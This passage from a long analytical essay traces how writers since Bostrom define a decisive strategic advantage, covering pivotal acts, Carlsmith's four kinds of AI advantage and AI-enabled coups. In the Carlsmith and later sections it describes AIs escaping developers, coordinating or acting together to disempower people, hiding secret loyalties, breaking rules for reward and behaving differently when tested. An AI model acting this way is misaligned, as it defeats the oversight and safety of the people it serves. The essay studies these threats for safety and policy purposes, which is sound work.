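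Kokotajlo's theory about cunning fit the history less well. The Aztecs had good intelligence about Cortés from the start, and Kokotajlo could not say whether they had been worse at diplomacy than the Spanish. But he found that they misjudged Spanish weapons and tactics and learned about them only by losing battles. The exercise is weak evidence, because the predictions were vague, he judged them himself, and his source was a nineteenth-century narrative. A commenter who follows more recent historians added that both empires were fairly new and very unpopular, and that the more fragmented Maya held out better. The commenter also noted that the Portuguese remained a minor power in India and achieved nothing of note in China at the time.

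Surprise seems to matter most when applying these cases to the whole world. Kokotajlo himself thought that if the Aztecs had spent twenty years watching the Spanish in the Caribbean, they could have defeated Cortés and even much larger invasions. A would-be world conqueror has to beat a series of opponents, and the later ones will have seen what happened to the first.

The essay's modern equivalents of armour and horses are mostly narrow tools that people could use, such as better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, analysing intelligence and writing propaganda. But on Kokotajlo's account the conquistadors also planned better than their opponents, and he imagines humans with AI advisers defeating humans without them. So the history supports the idea that a small lead can be enough, even for a disunited group (Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest). It doesn't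 show whether better tools would be enough when both sides plan equally well.

### Pivotal acts and domination

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Several of them concern what he calls a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would need.

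A pivotal act is narrower than world domination because it changes only who can build dangerous AI. A group that destroyed all the chips and the means of making more, and then went to prison, would have performed a pivotal act without dominating anyone. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a working definition that is closer to a pivotal act than to Bostrom's complete domination, because it requires only that the holder can stop others from developing stronger technology.

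Yudkowsky claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", acts that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and he argues that a system that is merely harmless would not stop them.

He then argues that people can't solve the problem with their current abilities, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. An AI that solved it would have to do things its owners could not have worked out themselves, and he thinks no system that could do this would be too weak to be dangerous. He also argues that developers could not easily limit such a system to the approved task, because skills generalise, just as learning to drive red cars also gives a system the ability to drive blue ones.

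Training adds a further difficulty. Developers can let a program fail a million times at an exercise that is easy to repeat, but they couldn't fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because other people would notice. The system would have to succeed in circumstances very different from its training, and Yudkowsky thinks this requires the kind of general ability that makes an AI dangerous.

These arguments are more persuasive against weak systems than against narrow ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does something no person could work out unaided, yet it is no threat on its own. Yudkowsky mentions it as evidence of what a superintelligence could do. It doesn't refute him, because it has not stopped anyone from building AI, but it shows that a task beyond the abilities of a program's owners need not require a dangerous agent.

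His case against narrow tools therefore depends on the pivotal act requiring a machine that acts in the world. This seems right for tiny machines that have to hunt down chips in what he calls "an incredibly complicated open environment". It is less clear for a tool that only produces a design for people to build and use. One participant in a related discussion hoped for an AI that was superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than people at other dangerous tasks, and thought this ability might be enough for a pivotal act. The reply was that this might work, but only if developers watched and shaped the system's internal workings, because confinement alone would not be nearly safe enough.

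In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later version of the list, *AGI Ruin*, most of these passages refer to a "pivotal use" instead. The new wording makes it clearer that somebody is using the AI, but the argument is the same.

### Christiano and Critch reply

Christiano answered in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from people, perhaps in an abrupt coup, but he thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that AI that did what its developers wanted could reduce the danger without needing a single decisive act, by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise use to grow.

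Christiano also pointed out that many of Yudkowsky's examples require an AI company to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. That advantage would also let the company dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over secretly and how strongly governments would respond. This seems to be a good objection to pivotal acts by force, because states would resist even an act with a limited purpose as they would a conquest.

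On whether people could keep doing the planning, Christiano expected early systems to carry out impressive technical projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and combining those skills in large collaborations, which would include many people at first and fewer over time. He also argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it, so people could safely use ideas they could not have come up with themselves.

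That is plausible for a new alloy or a proof, which engineers and mathematicians can test. A plan for defeating a rival state is much harder to check because nobody can run the war in advance. So people could direct superhuman research more easily than superhuman strategy. The stage Christiano describes might also be short. One reader commenting on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* stressed how hard it might be to stop at a system that can do research independently but isn't yet much more competent than people.

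Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected to the plan itself. He had met people who believed that the best or only way to reduce the risk was for one team with safe AI to forcibly, though perhaps not violently, shut down every other project. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that this reasoning is flawed and that the belief harms institutions that adopt it. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many separate acts, which would take more effort to coordinate but involve less extreme risks.

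Critch's alternative does not require any single actor to hold a decisive advantage. If governments, chip makers and AI companies each closed off part of the route to dangerous AI, the outcome might be as permanent as that of a pivotal act, even though none of them could dominate the others. Defenders of the original concept replied that a smooth process in which nobody deliberately did anything very large was unlikely to end well. Critch's proposal is also much less useful for winning than for preventing a disaster, because the participants have to agree on the goal and most of them would have a reason to refuse a bid for domination.

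### Barak and Edelman on short-term tools

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how dangerous useful AI would have to be. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman asked how much an AI would gain from planning far ahead. They distinguished systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a molecule, from systems that pursue long-term goals of their own. They argued that people could use the short-term systems and make the long-term decisions themselves, so a scheming AI would face people with powerful AI tools.

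Their main claim is that processing more information helps less as the time horizon gets longer. Weather forecasting illustrates why this might be true. Better computers have made forecasts for the next few days much more accurate, but they help very little in predicting the weather on a particular afternoon next year, because small disturbances grow until the forecast is unreliable. If politics and war are similarly unpredictable, a brilliant ten-year plan won't be much better than a sensible one. Most of the benefit of superhuman AI would then come from short tasks, and both sides would have AI that can do those.

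These tools are narrow in a different sense from a chess engine or a protein-folding program. Each has a short time horizon, but together they could cover every subject, much like Drexler's services. So the argument supports human planners with a very broad set of tools, and has little bearing on people who are ahead in only one or two fields. It also depends on people having short-term tools roughly as good as the scheming AI's own abilities.

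Unpredictability might not favour human planners as much as Barak and Edelman suggest. When long plans keep failing, whoever notices and revises them fastest has the advantage, and a machine could probably do that many times before a committee did it once. Small advantages also add up over a long contest. The grandmaster who lost with an older engine's help presumably understood long-term chess strategy very well, but that didn't make up for the weaker engine.

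It has also become harder to assume that AI tools will have short horizons. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

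According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings from 16 hours. At those rates, AI would reach it between late 2027 and the middle of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and METR's existing tasks could not confirm it.

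A system with a long time horizon need not have long-term goals. It can work for two days on an assigned task and then stop, which is still how Barak and Edelman's tools are supposed to work. A 50% success rate on separate tasks also doesn't show that a model could carry out a strategy for years against people trying to defeat it. But if people could hand over a month's work at a time, they would have less planning left to do and fewer chances to notice the work going in a direction they had not intended.

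## 2024: advantages held by several agents, and when a group counts as one

Barak and Edelman pictured a scheming AI opposed by people with AI tools. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), also considered worlds with many powerful AIs, none strong enough to win alone. He started from the common worry that developers must make AI safe on the "first critical try", because nobody could learn from a failure. He took that try to mean the first time AIs could disempower all humans if they tried, and distinguished four kinds of advantage that would put them in that position.

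| Kind of advantage | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the cooperation of other AI agents | An AI escapes from its developer, improves itself and defeats everyone who opposes it |
| Coordination | Some set of AI agents would succeed if they tried together, and they are able to act together | The AIs that run several countries' armed forces agree to turn on people |
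| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if some set of AI agents all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | A war breaks out, and within days many AIs separately seize money and computers |
| Long-term correlation | People would lose power if some set of AI agents all sought it over a long period, even without coordinating | An AI escapes in one country, another escapes elsewhere months later without knowing of the first, and people contain neither |

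### From one agent to several

The AI in Bostrom's four-phase takeover has a unilateral advantage, so disaster depends on one agent's choice. With a coordination advantage, every agent whose help is needed has to join, which offers some protection if the agents choose independently. If a takeover needed ten AIs and each had a 50% chance of joining, all ten would join about one time in a thousand. But AIs trained in similar ways might well make similar choices, and then the protection would largely disappear.

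Carlsmith argues that preventing a unilateral advantage could create a coordination advantage. If developers build an agent, A, so capable that only other powerful agents, B, C and D, can keep it in check, no single agent could take over, but the four together might be able to. People might need B, C and D because they need an AI to defend against an AI hacker, another to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow, and an automated army to face another automated army.

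This doesn't strictly follow, because the agents must also be able to coordinate. People might be able to monitor all their communication, and Carlsmith thinks that blocking unmonitored channels could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, though he is less hopeful about highly superintelligent ones. One reader of the essay pointed out that people in the past might have been alarmed to hear that everyone would rely on an AI in their phone for directions, yet nobody worries that Apple's assistant Siri will misdirect us all at once. Siri can't conspire, and dependence on machines gives them an advantage only if they can act on it, so the example supports the second half of the definition.

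People could also avoid relying on agents B, C and D. Carlsmith mentions AI systems that are not agents, ordinary technology whose behaviour people can verify, situations in which defence is much easier than attack, and human labour, but he still expects the dependence to be hard to avoid. Narrow tools are attractive because a program that checks code for flaws can't join a conspiracy, although the person who owns it still could. He adds in a footnote that we should also try to keep any human agent from being able to take over the world.

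### Advantages without a strategy

AIs with a correlation advantage don't have to work together. They might even be fighting each other while people lose control to all of them. Carlsmith gives two reasons they might act at about the same time. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many agents at once. Or one agent's attempt could prompt others to follow, because they expect a share of the gains or fear that they will be worse off if people catch the first one and tighten controls. In the second case, agents that had never communicated could become allies during the attempt, much as hesitant officers join a coup that seems to be succeeding.

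The length of time matters because people can recover from isolated attempts. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second starts, but they may not have if the attempts are a few days apart. A world that would collapse only if every AI rebelled at the same moment is fairly safe, whereas one that would collapse if they rebelled at any time over several years is in much more danger. The second kind of collapse is also easier to prevent, since people have longer to notice each attempt and respond. Cutting off communication between AIs would block a coordination advantage but not a correlation advantage.

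Carlsmith admits that this is "stretching the notion" of a decisive strategic advantage, because agents that don't coordinate may have no coherent strategy. The stretch seems larger than he suggests. Bostrom defines the advantage by what its holder gains, complete world domination, while the two correlation advantages are defined by what people lose. If a hundred AIs each seized a little territory and then fought over the rest, people would be powerless but nobody would dominate the world. Similarly, depositors who each want only their own savings can destroy a bank in a run, but it would be odd to say that they had an advantage over the bank or that any of them had won. The two correlation advantages help describe how vulnerable a society is, but they don't show that a group can hold a decisive strategic advantage without a shared plan.

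### When copies are one agent

Whether an advantage is unilateral depends on how we count agents, which is difficult for software that can run as thousands of copies. As a rough test, Carlsmith treats a set of AI instances as a single agent if they belong to the same lineage and are working towards the same "impartially-specified" outcome, meaning an outcome described without reference to any particular instance.

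Copies of one model that all want the same future for the world pass the test, as do updated versions that keep those goals and new AIs that the old ones have trained to share them. AIs from different companies that happen to have similar goals fail because they have separate histories. Copies that each care about their own survival also fail, since their goals conflict. Carlsmith compares the copies to human clones. If you are selfish, your clones are other people, because each looks after itself. Your clones count as you if you are altruistic, but an equally altruistic friend is still someone else.

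On this test, two sets of a thousand copies could behave identically for years even though one is a single agent and the other is a thousand agents. People might not find out which is which until the copies had a reason to betray each other. The test also doesn't measure whether the copies can work together. A thousand copies with the same goal but no means of communication might attack the same target twice, or one might reveal a plan that the others were counting on. They would count as a single agent and have no conflicting interests, but they would still need to exchange information and divide up the work. Carlsmith says he hasn't defined the test precisely, and that his argument should hold under other ways of counting agents.

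### Applying the four kinds to people

If we count individuals as the agents, a group of people with powerful tools has at most a coordination advantage, because nobody alive could take over the world alone. To have that advantage, its members would have to be able to act together and to win if they did.

The nuclear-armed states could presumably dictate to everyone else if they cooperated fully, but they don't have a coordination advantage because they distrust each other far too much to try. Better weapons would improve their chances of winning but would not reduce this distrust, which also defeated the Baruch Plan.

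Carlsmith suggests that some groups of people may already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, at least within a single country. For example, the armed forces of many states could probably overthrow their governments. He asks how much of our comfort about this depends on the members' good intentions and how much on other things. Many soldiers don't want to rule, and those who do must recruit strangers without being reported, persuade others to obey illegal orders, and trust their fellow plotters afterwards. AIs with bad intentions might face fewer of these obstacles, especially if they could communicate quickly and share goals. People with narrow tools would still face nearly all of them.

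### When a group is an agent

If a state counts as one agent, however, its advantage could be unilateral. A state is not one agent by Carlsmith's test, because its officials have different histories and goals. But he wrote the test for AIs, and philosophers have developed another for human organisations. In *Group agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be real agents over and above their members.

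In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs, and states that represent how it wants things to be, which work as goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. A thermostat might seem to meet these conditions trivially, so List adds a practical test. We have reason to think a group really is an agent if we can't explain its behaviour well without treating it as one.

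States seem to count as single agents. Scholars who study the Cold War often treat the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game, each with aims and expectations. Pettit (2023) likewise says that the states that represent societies internationally operate as group agents. A state's members need not agree for it to be an agent. American planners disagreed about what the atomic bomb was for, but the United States could still be an agent as long as its overall behaviour made sense in terms of aims and beliefs.

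A group agent needs some way of reaching collective judgements. According to *Collective Wisdom*, an expert panel or the committee that sets a central bank's interest rates might qualify, while a crowd of pedestrians would not. Cooperation alone is not enough. List says that when workers strike or villagers jointly provide something for everyone, the agents are still the individual people.

Taking control may therefore require only cooperation, because allies can settle the details of an attack beforehand. To keep control, they would need a lasting procedure for deciding questions nobody planned for, and the members would have to keep obeying it.

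### Three allies vote on a strike

List and Pettit also show why a group's judgements can go wrong even when every member reasons correctly. Suppose three allies have weapons that might disarm a nuclear-armed rival. They agree to strike only if (P) they have found every rival submarine and (Q) their interceptors will stop whatever the rival still launches. They vote as follows.

| | P: every submarine found? | Q: interceptors will work? | Strike? |
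|---|---|---|---|
| Ally A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ally B | Yes | No | No |
| Ally C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ally's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts P and Q and rejects the strike that everyone agreed should follow from them. List uses a court of three judges with the same pattern of votes to show that majority voting on each question can give a group inconsistent judgements.

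The outcome therefore depends on the procedure. If the allies vote on the strike itself, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on the two conditions and apply their agreed rule, they go to war although two of them think it a mistake. The reverse can happen when either of two reasons would be enough. *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, by Pettit, describes judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another believes only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Most of them favour a retrial, although most reject each reason for it. An alliance might likewise go to war when most of its members think each reason for doing so is false.

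This could happen often. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of accepting P and, independently, a 60% chance of accepting Q. Three allies would then contradict themselves in this way about 12% of the time. In a large assembly, about 36% of members would accept both conditions, so the assembly would almost certainly approve P, approve Q and reject the strike. The independence assumption is unrealistic, since allies share intelligence and influence each other. A group that talks until its members agree also avoids the paradox. But a real decision to strike would involve many more than two conditions, so in that respect the example probably understates the difficulty.

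### How command removes the paradox, and what it costs

List and Pettit generalise the problem with a theorem. Suppose a group's members may hold any consistent views and all count equally. Suppose also that the group decides each question from the votes on that question alone, using the same rule every time. Then no procedure that answers every question is guaranteed to give the group consistent judgements.

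Under a unanimity rule, the allies could act only on judgements that all of them share. They would never contradict themselves, but in the example they would agree on neither condition and so do nothing. Each ally would have a veto, so the rival could block action by frightening or bribing just one of them.

The allies could vote on P and Q and let the results decide whether to strike. This gives a definite answer but also a reason to lie. Ally B thinks the interceptors will fail and wants to avoid war. If it falsely votes no on P, the majority rejects P and the strike does not go ahead. The procedure works only if governments vote honestly when their own survival is at stake.

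Under **delegation to specialists**, the ally that knows most about each condition decides whether it is met. If C runs the submarine sensors and B runs the interceptors, the group judges both conditions unmet, and the earlier majorities overruled the only experts. This suits allies who each own a different narrow tool. But each specialist could block the strike or bring it about by misreporting what its tool shows, and the others might not be able to check.

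The allies could put one of themselves in command. If the commander's views are consistent, the group's will be too, whatever the others think. The alliance strikes if A commands, but not if B or C does. Armies and most governments in a crisis work this way, which is a large part of why a state can behave like one agent.

The members who give up their votes take on the risk. If A orders the strike and B was right about the interceptors, the rival may destroy B's cities. B also loses its protection after a victory, because A already controls the joint forces and could turn them on B, as Bostrom's conspirators turn on each other. Governments that foresee this will be reluctant to hand over command. In practice, allies often let a joint commander direct their troops during an operation but keep the decision to go to war. That limits the risk, but it leaves the most important decision subject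 to the paradox.

A coalition can become more like a unified agent in this way, but the more fully its members submit, the less reason there is to describe the advantage as theirs. If A has complete command and B and C can't withdraw, A holds the advantage and could dominate B and C along with everyone else. Much depends on whether B and C can still refuse, as an ally can if it keeps the codes to its own weapons, even when a treaty gives A command.

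Philosophers still dispute what the voting paradox tells us about groups. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the theorem's assumptions do not naturally describe how groups behave. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it calls a first empirical test and finds no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions, not about whether groups have minds. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares List and Pettit's account with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people come to share intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

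These objections matter less for decisive strategic advantage than for philosophy. A rival facing an alliance needs to know whether the alliance will reach a decision and whether its members will carry it out. Both depend on institutional design, and the rival doesn't need to know whether the alliance has a mind.

### Losing control when nobody wins

A commenter on *On first critical tries in AI alignment* objects that people could lose meaningful control without any AI, or group of AIs, gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The commenter thinks the most likely near-term danger is that, as AI becomes more capable, arrangements that keep people in control lose out to arrangements that don't. On this view, AIs might gain an advantage only later, as a result of the loss of control.

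Sotala's gradual shift of power, in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI, could have this result even if the AI never wanted anything. After some years, perhaps no company could reverse the change without ruining its business. Carlsmith's long-term correlation advantage comes close to describing this, but his definition requires AI agents that seek power.

The commenter also asked whether any group of people now has the kind of "control" that people fear losing. If none does, the danger may be failing to gain it. Another reader replied that no "we" currently exists that could stop everyone in the world from doing a particular kind of research, at least without a cataclysm. The reader thought the International Atomic Energy Agency comes closest, but its scope is limited and it works mainly by controlling access to physical materials. The reader was pessimistic about any plan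 that required a trusted group to gain a decisive advantage over all possible rivals, and even more pessimistic about people who pursued such a plan without realising it.

The first commenter answered that nobody would have to gain a new advantage, but a broad group that already had great collective power would have to be persuaded to use it well. This is an appealing alternative to a race, but it assumes that the group can act together. The major governments could probably stop dangerous research anywhere if they all agreed to, just as the three allies could strike if they all agreed to. They have the resources for a coordination advantage but not the procedures or the trust.

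The objection seems right about the danger, since a government that watched only for a potential world ruler could miss a loss of control in which no such ruler appeared. But it doesn't show that the concept of a decisive strategic advantage is mistaken. The concept was always about what a holder of that advantage could do, and a society can be in serious trouble even if no one holds it.

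## 2024 to 2026: governments, companies and coup plotters as holders

Carlsmith and his readers asked how people might lose control to AIs. From 2024, several writers who addressed governments focused more on what a state, a company or a few conspirators could do with a superintelligence that obeyed them. In their work, people hold the decisive strategic advantage, which AI gives them.

### A lead of two or three years

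In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the future of AI. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that states with superintelligence will completely dominate states without it. His argument does not depend on any particular weapon, because billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any person, would work on every kind of military technology, and robot factories would build what they designed.

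He says a country that falls behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth can make up for it with strengths elsewhere, but nothing could make up for lacking superintelligence. This is a direct reason to think a lead in one or two fields would not be decisive. The American atomic monopoly fits this argument fairly well, since the Soviet army in Europe did a lot to offset the bomb.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition did not have more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more.

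He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because AI might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth a little over ten years of ordinary progress, so two or three years would match the gap in the Gulf. One year would match it only if AI compressed the century into five years or less.

The war shows that a technological gap of this size can let one side destroy an army in open country. It is weaker evidence that such a gap allows domination, because the coalition stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein governed for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear forces too, but that is a separate and much more contested technical claim.

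The argument also needs the lead to last, a point Kokotajlo had to correct in his own argument. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips offered a third to a half as much performance for the money as Nvidia's, and noted that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought better American algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he expected China to steal those algorithms, or the finished AI itself, unless American laboratories became far more secure. A thief with a copy of an automated researcher could start its own rapid improvement, and might go faster if it cared less about safety.

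He wants the holder to be an alliance of democracies under American leadership, with a lead of about two years. The alliance could use part of the lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a dangerous moment. Once its victory was clear, it would offer China and others a deal in which they accept limits on dangerous AI, and the alliance shares the peaceful benefits and promises not to interfere in their affairs. This resembles a pivotal act performed by governments, since the purpose is to control who can build dangerous technology. Christiano's objection to pivotal acts by companies applies here too, because other states would know that a state strong enough to impose these limits could impose almost anything else.

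### Strategic monopoly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, begin from similar expectations but advise the United States not to seek a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many situations without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate.

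Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition. Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. Such dominance would be a very large advantage, but a nuclear-armed rival could still refuse to obey.

Each of these weapons is fairly specific, and engineers might build one without a superintelligence. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that superintelligence is "not merely a new weapon" because it would speed up all later military innovation. The route they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a world-class researcher and works at 100 times human speed. By simple multiplication, that equals a million researchers. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development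 would take a year. A rival three months behind would then be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since local allies made up most of the army that took the Aztec capital. The paper's recursion argument, that AI could speed up AI research, is a better reason to take a strategic monopoly seriously, though the speed-up is assumed rather than measured.

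### Taking power from inside

A government with a decisive lead over other countries could still lose power to its own officials or suppliers. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might do this. According to a shorter version with the same title, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk.

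**Singular loyalty.** Soldiers, police and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, so a leader who wants to overthrow the constitution risks being disobeyed. If machines that obeyed one person replaced them, that check would disappear. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a dictator with robotic police and a robotic army would no longer face the risk of coups and rebellions.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its customer while really serving someone else. For example, the head of an AI company could sell a government thousands of military systems that would follow the company's orders during a coup. This resembles bribing an army's officers, except that the systems could all be copies of one corrupted original.

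A few people might have **exclusive access** to AI that is superhuman at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. This would make the other two dangers worse. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, a head of state could ask the AI how to place loyal machines in the army, and a chief executive could use it to hide secret loyalties so well that nobody else could find them.

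The plotters would not need to defeat the whole army. According to the forum post, some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A coup requires much less than world domination because the plotters inherit a working state and its claim to be obeyed. The claim that a small force can be enough is also the best-supported part of the argument, since it rests on coups that happened, while the three risk factors are forecasts about systems that do not exist yet.

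Obedient AI systems could also let one person hold a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith observed that nobody alive could take over the world without other people's cooperation, and Bostrom thought that conspirators' fear of one another would restrain them. A person with a loyal AI workforce would need far fewer conspirators. Because the AIs would follow that person's aims, together they might be as unified as the single AI that Bostrom imagined.

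Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. If three companies each provided a third of an army's drones, a chief executive who had corrupted one third would still have to face the other two thirds.

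Some of this advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. He wants the leading laboratories to lock down their secrets so that China cannot steal them. Tight secrecy tends to restrict the best systems to a few people with clearances, which is the third risk factor. The conflict is only partial, because a company can protect a model's files from thieves and still let legislators, courts and auditors use the model. But a government racing in secret would probably deny them access.

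A successful plotter would gain control of one country, which normally falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. But if that country already had such an advantage over the rest of the world, the plotter would gain that advantage too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* therefore doubts whether a state that won an AI race could remain internally stable.

### What the definitions share

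*The three main doctrines* sorts expert opinion into three groups. In the dominance doctrine, people hold the advantage, because the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents with little effort and could then stop all other AI programmes by threats or force. The extinction doctrine makes largely the same assumptions about the speed and power of AI, but in it people lose control and the machines hold the power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many jobs but doesn't let anyone overpower everyone else.

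Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States might reassure countries that fear such an advantage. They use a strict definition from the researcher Coates, under which the holder must be able to get its preferred outcome "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published this autumn, use the idea more loosely to describe what the winner of a race might gain. Two of these three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

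| Work | Holder | What the holder must achieve | For how long | Is general AI assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | A project, later its AI | Complete world domination | Not stated | Not in the definition; yes in the takeover scenario |
| Situational Awareness | A state or alliance | Military dominance, even over nuclear powers | Possibly permanent | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues ("strategic monopoly") | A state | Complete control over rivals, including nuclear powers | Years, or indefinitely | Not in the definition; yes in the main route to it |
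| Davidson and colleagues | Officials or company leaders | Control of one state | Not stated | Yes, though the dangerous abilities are specific |
| *The three main doctrines* (dominance doctrine) | The first actor to build superintelligence | Neutralising all opponents at little cost | Possibly permanent | Yes |
| *Against racing to AGI* | A state, company or other actor | Control over others | Not stated | Mostly; specific abilities might be enough |
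| Patell and Guest | The United States | Its preferred outcome across all levers of power | Indefinitely | Yes |
| Rendall and colleagues | A state or other group | Taking over the world | Not stated | Yes |

All seven works published since 2024 allow for people to hold a decisive strategic advantage, and all seven rely on general AI in their main argument. Three leave some room for narrower systems. *Against racing to AGI* says explicitly that other levels of general or specific capability might be sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues define their two levels of dominance by what a weapon achieves, regardless of what produced it. According to Forethought, coup plotters need AI to surpass top experts only in the fields that matter for seizing power. But those fields include strategic planning, and Forethought ties the threat to AI that is "more broadly capable than humans".

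In these accounts, people choose the goal and give the orders, while a general AI invents many technologies at once, runs the factories, replaces soldiers and officials who might refuse, and often advises on strategy. This literature therefore doesn't show that people with narrow tools could dominate the world. Without the general AI, the human holder would be in something like the position of the American government in 1949, with an excellent weapon and ordinary means for everything else.

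The definitions also differ on how long the advantage must last. A weapon that disarmed every rival once could meet the dominance doctrine's requirement to neutralise them, but not Patell and Guest's requirement to stay on top indefinitely. Forethought's plotters might need only a few loyal battalions. People using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a weapon was decisive even if they agreed on every fact about it.

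### The assumption that the AI obeys

A government whose advantage comes from general AI keeps that advantage only while it controls the AI. *The three main doctrines* treats whether control can be kept as the main disagreement between the dominance and extinction doctrines. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a decisive strategic advantage by definition requires "one (collective) agent" to remain in control of the leading systems. It seems right that if a very fast takeoff makes loss of control more likely, it also makes any group of people less likely to end up with the advantage. This shouldn't reassure rivals, though, because an uncontrolled superintelligence might then have the advantage itself.

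Recent evidence makes it harder to assume that AIs will obey. Rendall and colleagues point to AIs that, to gain reward (the signal developers use to train them), knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. They cite reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. They also note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so an AI that obeys in tests may not obey elsewhere. Breaking rules for reward is very different from seeking power, but it suggests that developers have less control over their systems than the dominance doctrine assumes.

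A program that tracks missiles may fail, or an enemy may corrupt it, but it is unlikely to pursue goals of its own. People who could dominate with such narrow tools therefore seem likely to hold their advantage more securely than people who relied on a superintelligence.

### Small leads

*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead. It cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics is still progressing slowly. Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt from the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production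 before anyone can use them. Aschenbrenner would reply that robots will do the manufacturing, so the speed of progress in robotics is one of the main points in dispute.

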